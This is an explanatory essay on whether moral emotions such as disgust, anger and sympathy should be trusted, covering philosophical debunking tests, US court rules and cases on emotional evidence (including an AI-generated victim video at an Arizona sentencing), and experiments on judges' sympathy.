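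If May is right, some fears about bias are exaggerated, and the committee needn't worry much about the smell of the meeting room. An AI developer with thousands of raters has even less reason to worry, because unrelated feelings in different people partly cancel out unless something affects all the raters, such as a foul-smelling office they share. But these experiments tested disgust that had nothing to do with the case, so they provide little evidence about a committee that finds the transplant itself disgusting. Landy and Goodwin also point out that other feelings, such as anger, may matter much more. If the nurse's disgust follows from a judgment she has already made, setting the disgust aside won't change that judgment or remove any prejudice behind it.

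The rule about unrelated causes is also hard to follow, even for people who accept it. One of Wheatley and Haidt's participants remembered the hypnotic instruction and knew why the word disgusted her, but reported that the disgust affected her ratings anyway. Another problem is that an unrelated feeling can lead someone to a relevant fact. Suppose the chaplain's foul mood leads him to notice that the surgeon's slides leave out two deaths, which everyone else has missed. The committee should still ignore his mood, but it should ask about the deaths.

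### Evolutionary origins

A feeling can be about the case and still come from a disposition that has nothing to do with right and wrong. Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) illustrates this with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Suppose a man who believes this discovers that somebody once slipped him the pill. He would have believed it whatever happened at Waterloo, so he should suspend his belief until he finds independent evidence, such as a history book. He shouldn't conclude that Napoleon won, because the discovery doesn't show that either.

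An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill. It needs four premises:

1. People have a certain moral response because natural selection favoured ancestors who had it.
2. Selection would have favoured the response whether or not the acts that provoke it are wrong.
3. A response that people would have had either way gives them no reason to think the acts are wrong.
4. They have no independent reason to think so.

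If people would feel disgust at an act whether or not it was wrong, their disgust doesn't justify condemning it. Haidt's story of a brother and sister who have sex is probably an example. Inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so selection would have favoured disgust at incest even if there were nothing wrong with it. The siblings use contraception, which removes that danger, but people still feel disgusted. But suppose a nurse feels uneasy whenever a doctor's explanation is about to mislead a patient, because she has spent twenty years listening to patients who found out too late. Her capacity for unease evolved, but her unease passes the test because she learned when to feel it from patients who had been misled.

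Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Natural selection also gave people eyes, but that is no reason to distrust sight. Seeing a cliff edge helped our ancestors survive because the edge was really there. Debunkers claim that moral responses are different, because parents who felt bound to look after their children would have left more descendants even if no such duty existed.

Stich applies the argument to disgust. He calls it a "kludge", a clumsy device that evolution put together from defences against poisons and parasites and that later became part of people's moral psychology. He concludes that there is no reason to expect wisdom in repugnance, disagreeing with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks it is sometimes wise. But clumsy origins don't show that disgust works badly now. Stich's evidence that it does is the hypnosis and pizza-box experiments, which look weaker since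 Landy and Goodwin's review. He did warn readers to take all his empirical claims with a big grain of salt.

### Local and global debunking

Joyce thinks natural selection explains why people make moral judgments at all, so all these judgments lack justification unless someone finds independent support for them. His argument doesn't help a committee decide which of its feelings to discount, because the committee would have to discount all of them.

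Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer discount only some moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer discusses Greene's research on how people judge killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. He argues that people evolved a strong emotional aversion to killing at close range, with their hands or with sticks and stones, because for most of human history they could kill each other only that way. They evolved no such aversion to pulling a switch that diverts the trolley. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, so he concludes that people should discount their horror at pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They can keep the thought that five deaths are worse than one, which seems to him more like an insight of reason.

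Selim Berker argues in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that evolution presumably influenced both responses, so an evolutionary origin can't distinguish them. Singer's claim that closeness is morally irrelevant does distinguish them, but he reached it through ordinary ethical reasoning. If the claim is true, it discredits the horror without evidence from brain scans or evolutionary history, and if it is false, that evidence can't make the argument sound.

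Greene accepts that he needs a moral assumption, but he answers that science can still show people what their judgments respond to, which they often don't know. If researchers found that juries were treating black and white defendants differently, everyone could see what was wrong with the verdicts, because everyone agrees that race is irrelevant. This answer is fair in the case of race but works less well for the footbridge case, since many people who have thought carefully about it still believe there is something especially wrong with using a man's body to stop the trolley.

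Guy Kahane objects in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that debunking some moral judgments on evolutionary grounds tends to undermine others too. Utilitarians need the premise that suffering is bad, but few attitudes have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than hatred of pain, since animals that didn't mind injuries would not have survived long. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the horror at pushing someone off the footbridge in the trolley problem, it should also discredit this premise, which would undermine Greene and Singer's own position as well as their opponents'.

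Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered in 2012 that evolution doesn't discredit every moral belief. It can explain why people care about their relatives and neighbours, but it is unlikely to have favoured the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, so people who hold that belief probably reached it by reasoning. This is plausible, but it defends only impartiality, which requires people to count everyone's suffering equally. They also need to show that suffering is bad, which impartiality leaves open. Singer could say that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad, but his opponents could reply that they know just as directly that it is wrong to push a man to his death.

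Kahane also points out that debunking arguments assume that moral truth is independent of human attitudes. If an act is wrong because guilt or anger about it is appropriate, as neo-sentimentalists think, there may be no separate truth that feelings shaped by natural selection could fail to match.

The origin test seems most useful when a feeling has a more recent and specific history. Suppose a man learns that his disgust at interracial marriage came from schoolbooks whose authors wanted to preserve segregation. They would have written those books whatever the truth about such marriages, so his disgust is much like the Waterloo belief. Few of his other moral feelings came from those books, so he can discard this one without discarding the rest.

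### Calm judges and angry ones

Another approach looks at the state of the person who has the feeling rather than the feeling's history. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against people's "considered judgments" about particular cases, the ones they make when their sense of justice is likely to be working properly. He left out judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

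If a committee member owns shares in the company that breeds the pigs and feels enthusiastic whenever the surgeon speaks, Rawls would exclude her verdict. But if the nurse is still disgusted when she is calm, has read everything the hospital sent her, and has nothing to gain either way, he would not object to the judgment she bases on that disgust. His rule allows for feelings, since a calm person can be sure that slavery is vile.

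Alison Jaggar's *Love and Knowledge* (1989) gives a strong reason to doubt that calm people always judge better. She describes "outlaw emotions", which people in subordinate positions feel when they are supposed to feel something else. For example, someone tells a racist joke at work, and everyone laughs except the person it is about, who is angry. Because the angry person is upset and has a personal stake, a rule like Rawls's would set her judgment aside and keep the judgments of the people who laughed. But they may be calm only because the joke doesn't harm them. Jaggar thinks such anger is often the first sign that something is wrong with a situation everyone else accepts, and that the angry person may need time to work out what is wrong.

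The requirement of having no personal stake has a similar problem. People who benefit from an arrangement often don't notice that they do, so they consider themselves neutral. A surgeon who thinks nurses complain too much, for example, probably doesn't see himself as an interested party.

Jaggar thinks the anger of subordinate people is more likely to be appropriate, though not always right. She considers an emotion appropriate if it is characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or would help to bring one about. Applying this standard takes a good deal of moral knowledge, including knowledge of who is subordinate to whom. That is often obvious, but people who are losing an unfair advantage can also feel downtrodden, and their anger feels the same to them as it would if they really were.

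Rawls's defenders can accept much of this. His conditions concern a person's state of mind, not her position in society, so they don't exclude a woman who has been the target of such jokes and thinks about one calmly ten years later. A committee that wanted to follow both philosophers could look for people like her, but it would still miss something if she was calm because she had given up.

### Swapping irrelevant features

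A feeling is suspect if it changes when only something irrelevant changes. To test for this, the committee changes only one feature of the case, one that shouldn't matter, and checks whether the feeling changes too. If its members would be just as angry with a surgeon for hiding a complication from a rude patient as from a charming one, their anger passes the test. If they pity only the charming patient, they should trust their pity less.

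People's reactions do fail this test. In a 1975 experiment by Harold Sigall and Nancy Ostrove, people gave an attractive burglar a much lighter sentence than an unattractive one. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes a similar pattern in its title. Group membership can matter too. Scientific American's *Morality Stinks (Especially If You're Gay)* reports an experiment in which a foul smell made heterosexual students feel less warmly towards gay men. The smell had no significant effect on their feelings about the other groups in the study or their opinions about gay marriage, so it may have affected how they felt about people more than what they thought those people should be allowed to do.

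The evidence about nearness is mixed. Greene and Jay Musen asked people about a typhoon in a poor country. About two thirds thought they would be obliged to help if they were there on vacation, but only about a third thought so if they were at home, watching the same scene through a friend's phone. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann objected in 2013 that someone nearby also tends to know more, be able to do more, and share a group with the victims. In five experiments that held these factors constant, they found that distance alone made no difference.

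Nagel and Waldmann's objection applies whenever someone uses this test. Changing one feature often changes another, and the feeling may be a response to the second. In Sigall and Ostrove's experiment, people gave a swindler a slightly longer sentence when she was described as attractive. They may have thought she had used her looks to cheat her victim, which would make her looks part of the crime.

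Someone also has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant, and people often disagree about this. A father who would run into a fire for his own daughter but not for a stranger's fails the test if family ties are irrelevant, but most people think they are relevant. A feeling can also be consistent enough to pass several versions of the test and still be mistaken, as when a man is equally disgusted by every interracial couple, whatever their looks, age or income.

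### Giving reasons

The last test is whether a person can give reasons for her feeling. The participants who condemned Dan for choosing discussion topics gave poor reasons or none. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another called him a "popularity-seeking snob", and a third wrote that she didn't know why it was wrong, "it just is". By contrast, if the nurse can point to a paragraph in the consent form that describes an experiment as a treatment, the committee can read it and check whether she is right.

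People can give reasons that had nothing to do with their feeling. The participant who remembered the hypnotic instruction reported that she would wonder why she felt disgusted "and then make up a reason". A committee that only asks for reasons will therefore accept the feelings of people who are good at inventing reasons, who may well be the people with the most education. It also has to check whether the reasons are true. It can then ask whether the feeling would remain if the reasons stopped applying. If the hospital rewrites the misleading paragraph and the nurse is as disgusted as before, the paragraph probably wasn't what disgusted her.

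A person may also have a good reason she can't state because, as May points out, she may have reached her judgment by unconscious reasoning. Most English speakers know that "the red big barn" sounds wrong, but few can give the rule. So when somebody can't explain a feeling, its track record matters, as it did for Fischer's Steve. If an experienced nurse says "something is off with this patient", the patient should be checked again, even if the nurse can't say what she has seen. How long the person has had to think also matters, since Jaggar's angry colleague might fail the test on the day of the joke and pass it easily a month later.

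### When the tests disagree

Suppose a surgeon gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug and blamed a nurse in his report. The nurse is furious, and the hospital has to decide whether he treated her unjustly.

The nurse's anger is about the matter the hospital is judging, so it passes the test of unrelated causes. It would fail if it affected her vote on the transplant. On origins, a debunker could say that anger at mistreatment evolved because it frightened off people who might exploit us, and that it would have evolved whether or not the exploitation was unjust. Rawls's conditions would exclude her judgment, because she is upset and has a great deal to gain. Jaggar's argument implies that the hospital should listen to her especially carefully, because a nurse has less power than a surgeon, and the surgeon's colleagues may be calm only because he didn't blame them.

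Now suppose she shrugged it off when he did the same thing to another nurse two years ago. Her current anger then fails the consistency test, because the victim's identity doesn't change how unjust the act was. But the test can't show whether she is too angry now or should have been angry two years ago.

If she can produce a drug chart with the surgeon's initials next to the dose, the disagreement hardly matters, because the chart would convince someone who had never been angry with him and the hospital can decide the case on it. If there is no chart, the choice of test may decide the outcome. Only two people know who gave the dose, and both are upset and stand to gain. A hospital that followed Rawls's conditions strictly would therefore set aside what each of them feels about it and rely on colleagues who weren't in the room.

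## How courts admit, limit and exclude emotion

American courts can't ask jurors much about their feelings, because juries deliberate in secret and don't have to explain their verdicts. So judges control emotion indirectly, by keeping some material away from the jury and by telling jurors which feelings to set aside. What judges allow depends heavily on the question the jury is answering. A feeling that shouldn't affect whether jurors find a man guilty may properly influence his sentence.

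### Relevant but inflammatory evidence

Suppose a man is on trial for stabbing his neighbour, and the prosecutor wants to show the jury photographs of the body. If the man claims self-defence and the photographs show wounds in the back, they are strong evidence against him. If he says he was in another city, and everyone agrees how the neighbour died, the photographs prove almost nothing in dispute, but they may still make the jurors angry enough to want somebody punished.

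Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge in a federal trial may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. Most states have a similar rule. The committee that drafted Rule 403 defined unfair prejudice in a note as an "undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", which is "commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one". The committee also advised judges to consider whether a warning to the jury would work and whether the prosecutor could prove the same thing another way.

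Bandes (2016) cites this definition in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in the Law?* as a sign that lawyers still regard emotion as the enemy of reason. But she leaves out the words "though not necessarily", and the rule tolerates more emotion than her summary suggests. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it upsets people. And because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the benefit, a judge who finds them about equal should admit the evidence.

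The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Johnny Lynn Old Chief was charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction, but the prosecutor insisted on showing the jury the court record, which revealed that Old Chief had seriously injured someone in an assault. The Court held, five to four, that the trial judge should have kept the record out, because the admission would have proved the same fact and the details might have tempted jurors to convict him for being violent instead of for having the gun. However, Justice David Souter added that prosecutors can usually refuse such an offer, because they may show jurors the "human significance" of the facts. A prosecutor in a murder trial doesn't have to replace a witness's account of the killing with a statement that the victim is dead.

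In at least one situation, the rules treat emotion as a reason to trust evidence. Courts normally exclude hearsay, such as a witness's report of what someone else said outside court. But they make an exception for an "excited utterance", a remark about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. If a bystander screams that the blue car went through a red light, a witness can repeat this to the jury. Bandes explains that the rule's drafters thought a person in that state would have no time to make up a lie. She objects that stress distorts perception and memory, so the bystander may be sincere but wrong about the car.

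### Grief at sentencing

John Booth and an accomplice robbed and murdered an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, in their Baltimore home in 1983. At Booth's sentencing, the prosecutor read the jury a victim impact statement, an account of how the crime had affected the family. It described the son's depression and poor sleep, and included his comment that his parents had been "butchered like animals". The jury sentenced Booth to death.

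In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence by five votes to four and barred victim impact statements from capital sentencing. Justice Lewis Powell argued that a jury choosing between life and death should consider the defendant's own blameworthiness. A killer often knows nothing about his victim's family, so their suffering may have little bearing on how wicked his choice was. Powell also thought the statements would make sentences arbitrary, because some families describe their grief better than others and some victims leave no family. He worried that a defendant might be more likely to be sentenced to death for killing someone the community admired. A defendant could also hardly challenge the statement without attacking the victim's character in front of the jury, which would probably hurt his case.

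The dissenting judges replied that the law often punishes people for results they didn't fully control. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a bank robber who aims at a guard and pulls the trigger. If he kills the guard, he may be executed, but if the gun misfires, he can't be, though his moral guilt is the same.

Four years later, after changes in the Court's membership, the dissenters' view won in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had killed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, and had stabbed her three-year-old son, Nicholas, who survived. At the sentencing hearing, Nicholas's grandmother testified that he cried for his mother and didn't seem to understand why she didn't come home. The Court ruled six to three that the Constitution doesn't forbid this kind of testimony.

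Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the harm a crime does has always been relevant to its punishment. He also thought *Booth* had made sentencing one-sided, because defendants could present almost anything in their favor while the state could say very little about the people they had killed. Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist had spoken for him. Rehnquist denied that testimony about victims invited jurors to rank them by their worth, because it was meant to show that each victim was an individual. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, answered that evidence about a victim unrelated to the defendant's guilt or character could only encourage jurors to decide by emotion.

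Rehnquist's argument about harm seems right, since Nicholas's loss is a real consequence of what Payne did, but it doesn't answer Powell's worry about arbitrariness. Two killers may do equal harm, yet one jury may hear from an eloquent grandmother and the other from nobody. The first jury then has better evidence of the harm, but no reason to think it was greater than in the second case.

*Payne* also left part of *Booth* in force. Relatives may describe their loss to a capital jury, but they may not give their opinions of the crime or the defendant, or ask for a particular sentence. The Supreme Court reminded Oklahoma's courts of this in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), after three relatives of the victims asked a jury to impose death. So a widow may tell the jury that she hasn't slept properly since the murder, which this report treats as a fact about harm, but not that the murderer should die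 for it, which it treats as a vote.

Nicholas's crying also shows why courts treat the same feeling differently at different stages of a case. It doesn't help identify the killer, so a judge would have good reason to exclude it while the jury was deciding whether Payne was guilty. Once the jury has convicted him and is deciding his punishment, how badly he hurt the boy becomes relevant. The Federal Rules of Evidence, including Rule 403, mostly don't apply at sentencing. Federal capital cases have their own balancing test, which lets the judge exclude information if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its value even slightly, whereas Rule 403 requires that it do so substantially.

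### Sympathy, "mere" and otherwise

Judges also try to control emotion by instructing jurors. A California jury convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a fifteen-year-old girl. His relatives then testified that he had been peaceful, a psychiatrist described his shame and fear about sexual problems, and Brown asked for mercy. The judge told the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling".

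Brown's lawyers argued that this instruction told jurors to ignore the point of the evidence they had just heard. Earlier decisions required a capital jury to consider anything in a defendant's character or past that might justify sparing him, and such evidence works largely by arousing sympathy. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the instruction by five votes to four. Rehnquist thought a reasonable juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy unrelated to the evidence. Jurors could therefore pity Brown because of the psychiatrist's testimony, but not, for example, because he looked young for his age. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that a sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime.

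This distinction is sensible and resembles the one between integral and incidental feelings, but jurors may well have missed it in the instruction. "Mere" comes directly before "sentiment" at the start of a long list, and a juror could easily think it applied only to that word. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed to cases in which prosecutors had told jurors that the instruction ruled out sympathy for the defendant.

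Bandes objects instead that jurors hear warnings about sympathy but not about the anger and disgust that capital defendants often provoke. The instruction in Brown's case did mention passion and prejudice, but neither word would necessarily make a juror think of his own disgust. Bandes describes a capital jury in which a woman said she felt sorry for the defendant, and the others scolded her for letting emotion sway her. They thought the victim and his family deserved her sympathy instead, apparently without regarding this as emotional too.

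Jurors in capital trials assess a defendant's remorse with no instructions on how to do so. Bandes reports that a perceived lack of remorse is one of the main reasons juries choose death. The defendant may never testify about remorse, so jurors look for it in his face and posture in court. There is no evidence that people can detect remorse this way, and Bandes cites research suggesting that the defendant's race, youth or mental disability can distort their impressions. Medication might also make a remorseful defendant look bored. Even if remorse should count in his favour, the jury is weighing its guess about what he feels.

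### When emotion makes a whole trial unfair

In *Payne*, Rehnquist wrote that evidence violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if it is so prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair. This limit applies to both verdicts and sentences, in state and federal courts, but it is much harder to invoke than Rule 403.

Brenda Andrew relied on it after an Oklahoma jury convicted her of murdering her estranged husband, Rob, and sentenced her to death. Her lover, James Pavatt, had confessed to the shooting and denied that she was involved. At her trial in 2004, prosecutors presented evidence about her sexual partners over two decades, the clothes she wore to dinner, and the underwear she packed for a holiday. In his closing argument, a prosecutor showed the jury her thong. The state later conceded that much of this evidence was irrelevant.

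A federal court can overturn a state conviction only if the state's judges unreasonably applied law that the Supreme Court had already clearly established. The federal appeals court rejected Andrew's claim, ruling that Rehnquist's remark in *Payne* didn't establish any such law. In *Andrew v. White* (2025), the Supreme Court held that it did. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Andrew's trial had been unfair. It told the appeals court to consider how relevant the evidence was, how much it had harmed her case, and whether the trial judge had given the jury any warnings that might have reduced that harm. The appeals court had to consider the verdict and the sentence separately, since the jury might have had enough sound evidence to convict her and still have sentenced her to death because it despised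 her. The standard strongly favoured the state, because Andrew could succeed only by showing that no fair-minded judge could think the trial had been fair.

### The Pelkey video

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation near Phoenix, Arizona. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends spoke, and then the court watched a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey addressed Horcasitas. It had Pelkey's face and voice and introduced itself as a recreation. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, it told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had suggested the video after struggling to work out what he would have said.

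Although the avatar expressed forgiveness, the family had asked for the maximum sentence. CBS News reported that the judge, Todd Lang, mentioned their anger after saying that he "loved that AI". He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). The message of forgiveness may have helped to lengthen the sentence, because a likeable, forgiving victim makes the killing seem a greater loss.

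On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The judges had no doubt that the video had influenced the length of the sentence. They objected that it didn't record anything Pelkey had said or done, and that it presented his sister's ideas about him as his own words. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, had also argued that the video carried too much emotional weight and that her client had no real chance to rebut it. In the language of *Payne*, she told KJZZ that the court had found the video unduly prejudicial and the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

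The state and the family reasonably replied that the video was clearly credited to Pelkey's sister and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The avatar also said at the start that it was AI, so nobody tricked the judge. But knowing where a feeling comes from doesn't always stop it from affecting a person. Wheatley and Haidt's participant remembered the hypnotic instruction and felt the disgust anyway. A familiar-sounding voice may likewise move a judge who knows that a computer produced it.

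Wales told KJZZ that if people thought the video was too emotional, "good. That was the point." She had wanted to humanize her brother, and the law gives her a right to try. She could have told the court that she thought Chris would have forgiven Horcasitas, and the judge could have treated this as a sister's opinion. Her own grief was real and the court was right to hear it, but the forgiveness in the video was a feeling she attributed to a man who could no longer confirm it. Prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, so the ruling on the sentence may not be final.

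### Emotion as force and emotion as appraisal

These rules often seem to treat emotion as something that happens to jurors and interferes with their thinking. But criminal law also has to judge defendants' emotions, which it often treats as capable of being more or less reasonable. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described both approaches in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law* (1996).

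On the mechanistic conception, an emotion is a force that contains no thought and can overwhelm a person. On the evaluative conception, an emotion expresses an appraisal. For example, an angry man thinks that someone has wronged him or someone he cares about, and he can be right or wrong about this. He is also partly responsible for what makes him angry, since people can examine their attitudes and gradually change them.

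The two conceptions differ on why a killing in the heat of passion may count as manslaughter instead of murder. Suppose one man kills a stranger he has just caught torturing his child, and another kills a stranger for overtaking him on the motorway. Both are so furious that they lose control. Courts have traditionally required adequate provocation, which only the first man has. If the force of the emotion were the excuse, both men should receive the same leniency. Kahan and Nussbaum thought the evaluative conception explained the requirement better, because the first man's anger reflects a proper concern for his child, while the other man's reflects an absurd idea of what drivers owe him.

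In practice, the law mixes mechanistic and evaluative views of emotion. Courts also ask whether a killer had time to cool down, which suggests that emotion is a force that fades. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American criminal law, reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer was under "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse. The disturbance requirement could be purely mechanistic, but deciding whether the explanation or excuse is reasonable requires an appraisal.

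A serious problem with the evaluative conception is that somebody has to decide which emotions are reasonable. Courts long treated a husband's fury at finding his wife with another man as a classic case of adequate provocation, and that judgment depended on ideas about a husband's rights over his wife. Kahan and Nussbaum replied that mechanistic language leaves such ideas in the law and makes them harder to criticise, because a court can present them as facts about human nature. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mechanistic conception is neutral, but it doesn't protect a defendant from a jury with bad values.

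### Kahan and Nussbaum on disgust

Kahan and Nussbaum later disagreed about disgust, although both still thought that emotions contain appraisals. They published opposing essays in Bandes's edited collection *The Passions of Law* (1999), and Nussbaum developed her view in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004).

Nussbaum thinks disgust is nearly always a bad basis for law. People who feel disgust see its object as a contaminant, and she thinks the emotion expresses discomfort with their own animal bodies and mortality. Societies have repeatedly projected disgust onto groups such as Jews, women and gay men. She contrasts disgust with indignation, which concerns a wrong or a harm and can be explained to someone who doesn't share it.

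One of Nussbaum's main examples is Stephen Carr, who in 1988 shot two women, killing one, after seeing them have sex on the Appalachian Trail in Pennsylvania. Carr wanted to argue that the sight had provoked him, and he offered evidence about his upbringing to explain his revulsion. The courts refused to treat this as provocation. Their refusal is hard to explain on a purely mechanistic view, since his revulsion may have been very strong. Nussbaum argues that the women had done nothing to him, so a reasonable person would have had nothing to be provoked by.

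Kahan could accept the result in Carr's case because he didn't think the law should honour every kind of disgust. He argued that disgust is indispensable for recognising and condemning certain kinds of cruelty. Someone who felt only mild disapproval of a man who tortured people for fun would be missing something about the crime. Kahan also thought that people who believe in equality should direct disgust at cruelty and bigotry instead of leaving it to their opponents. In his view, societies change what they find disgusting rather than giving up disgust, and judges who claim to decide without it are often deceiving themselves.

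Kahan discussed the case of Beldotti, a Massachusetts murderer who had killed a woman in a sadistic sexual attack and later asked the state to return some of his belongings, including sexual equipment. The court refused, partly because returning them would cause public outrage and disgust. Kahan thought disgust was the real reason and a perfectly good one. Someone on Nussbaum's side could answer that a murderer should lose the things connected with his crime whether or not anyone finds them disgusting, in which case the court didn't need to rely on disgust.

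This dispute is partly about how well disgust separates more serious crimes from less serious ones. Georgia once allowed a death sentence for any murder that was "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman". In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned a sentence that rested on these words, because an ordinary person could apply them to almost any murder. If people feel disgust at nearly every murder, they can't use it to identify the worst ones, even if it is appropriate every time. Kahan has a good case that disgust helps people notice cruelty. To justify using it in sentencing, he would also have to show that it separates the cruellest murders from the rest and doesn't depend on who the defendant is.

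Nussbaum accepted a limited role for disgust in law. She agreed that someone who has to live beside a stinking pit suffers a real harm, and that nuisance law can protect him. A court can then count his disgust as an injury without assuming that it gives him special insight into right and wrong.

### Whether judges can obey the rules

All these rules assume that people can set a feeling aside when they have to. Judges often claim to be good at this. At her Supreme Court confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan said that judging was "law all the way down", even in very close cases. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports six experiments, with about 1,800 American and Canadian judges, that tested whether judges can set their feelings aside.

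Between 2008 and 2013, the researchers gave judges at training conferences short written cases to decide. They randomly assigned each judge one version of a case, and the judges answered anonymously. The versions differed mainly in how sympathetic a person in the case was, which was supposed to be irrelevant to the legal question.

In the first experiment, judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some read that he wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant, and others that he had come to track down someone who had stolen drug money from a cartel. Wistrich and colleagues call the second man the "killer", though the case didn't mention any plan to kill. The judges ruled against the father 44% of the time (102 of 234) and against the cartel's man 60% of the time (154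 of 257). Since the judges were assigned to the two versions at random, at least about one in six would probably have read the statute differently if the other man had been the defendant.

The second experiment used an imaginary law that protected medical marijuana users if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would help them. The defendant had obtained his doctor's statement only after his arrest, and the judges had to decide whether that was too late. When he was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, 84% of the judges dismissed the charge. When he was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures, on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, only 54% did. The gap was very large among New York judges (81% against 38%) but almost disappeared among Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials (76% against 74%). Specialised experience may have narrowed the gap among the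 Canadians, but the comparison included only 36 of them, and experience made no clear difference elsewhere.

The other four experiments produced gaps in the same direction:

| Case | Ruling or award | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a jail's policy of strip-searching everyone | Ruled for the person searched | 84% (student protester) | 50% (armed robber) |
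| Bankruptcy with unpaid credit card debt | Cancelled the debt | 52% (trip to help a sick mother) | 32% (spring break) |
| Disputed drug test and locker search | Admitted the evidence | 44% (marijuana) | 55% (heroin) |
| Lake pollution that poisoned a swimmer | Median punitive damages | $1 million (polluter from the judge's state) | $1.5 million (polluter from another state) |

Some of these results are better evidence than others that emotion swayed the judges. Wistrich and colleagues admit that a debtor who was caring for her mother might seem more likely to have meant to repay, which is relevant to fraud. In the drug case, throwing out the evidence also harms the public more if the defendant was selling heroin, and the overall difference was only marginally significant. The visa and marijuana cases are more convincing because it is hard to see how a sick daughter could affect what counts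 as a forged document. However, the experimenters never measured the judges' feelings, and they had no neutral defendant for comparison, so they can't tell whether judges were bending the law to help the father or to punish the cartel's man.

Wistrich and colleagues also deliberately made the cases close. They don't think judges often ignore clear law because they like somebody, and they point out that most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. They varied judges' feelings about the people in the case but did not test incidental moods.

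### Sympathy in the sentence and in the statute

Wistrich and colleagues accept some judicial sympathy. Some federal judges in the visa experiment also had to choose a sentence, and they gave the cartel's man about two and a half months more than the father, regardless of how they had ruled on the forgery. The researchers consider this defensible because judges are supposed to consider a defendant's motives at sentencing. But the meaning of "forging an identification card" should be the same for both men, whatever their motives.

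The federal judges could lawfully help the father by showing mercy in his sentence, so they had less reason than the state judges to bend the statute for him. Wistrich and colleagues say they bent it anyway. About 49% ruled against the father and 63% against the cartel's man, which fits that claim, but with only 96 judges, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It is therefore still unclear whether judges become more careful with the statute when they can show mercy in the sentence.

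A judge's sympathy when sentencing mostly affects one defendant, but sympathy when interpreting a statute can affect people in later cases. Suppose an appeals court interprets a law generously because the first person to sue under it is likeable. Everyone who sues later benefits, including people the judges would have disliked. The law's meaning then depends partly on who happened to sue first. If that person had been unpleasant, the court might have read the law narrowly, and a likeable person would then lose under it ten years later.

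The strip-search experiment suggests that sympathy influences judges less when they think about those other people. When the student sued only for herself, judges ruled for her 34 percentage points more often than for the robber. When she sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, the gap fell to 14 points, a marginally significant change. An earlier version of the experiment found no such sympathy. In that version, Ohio appellate judges ruled for a nun arrested at an antiwar protest less often than for an armed robber, though the difference could have been due to chance.

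A feeling may be even harder to set aside when it affects what someone thinks he saw. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kahan and others showed people a video of a protest. Liberals tended to see violence if they believed the protesters were against abortion, and a peaceful demonstration if they believed the protesters supported gay rights. Conservatives did the opposite. An instruction to ignore emotion won't help a juror who thinks he is just describing what the video shows.

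### Maroney's reply

Maroney (2015), in *Why Choose?*, accepts that the experiments found something important but argues that they tested only the affect heuristic, not judicial emotion in general. In this heuristic, a quick feeling of liking or disliking stands in for a harder judgment. Judges who read one page about a dying accountant and ticked a box had little time to develop any other emotional response.

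Maroney describes emotions as usually including more complicated appraisals, which may be accurate or inaccurate and fair or unfair. They can also develop slowly. She imagines a judge sentencing a drug addict whose fraud caused an elderly widow to lose her home. The widow and her children give a harrowing statement. The addict sincerely wants to recover, the best treatment is outside prison, and his children will enter an underfunded foster system if he is imprisoned. A conscientious judge may feel pity for everyone involved, anger about the fraud, and fear that a lenient sentence would hurt her chances of re-election. Except for the fear about re-election, these feelings point to things the judge ought to consider.

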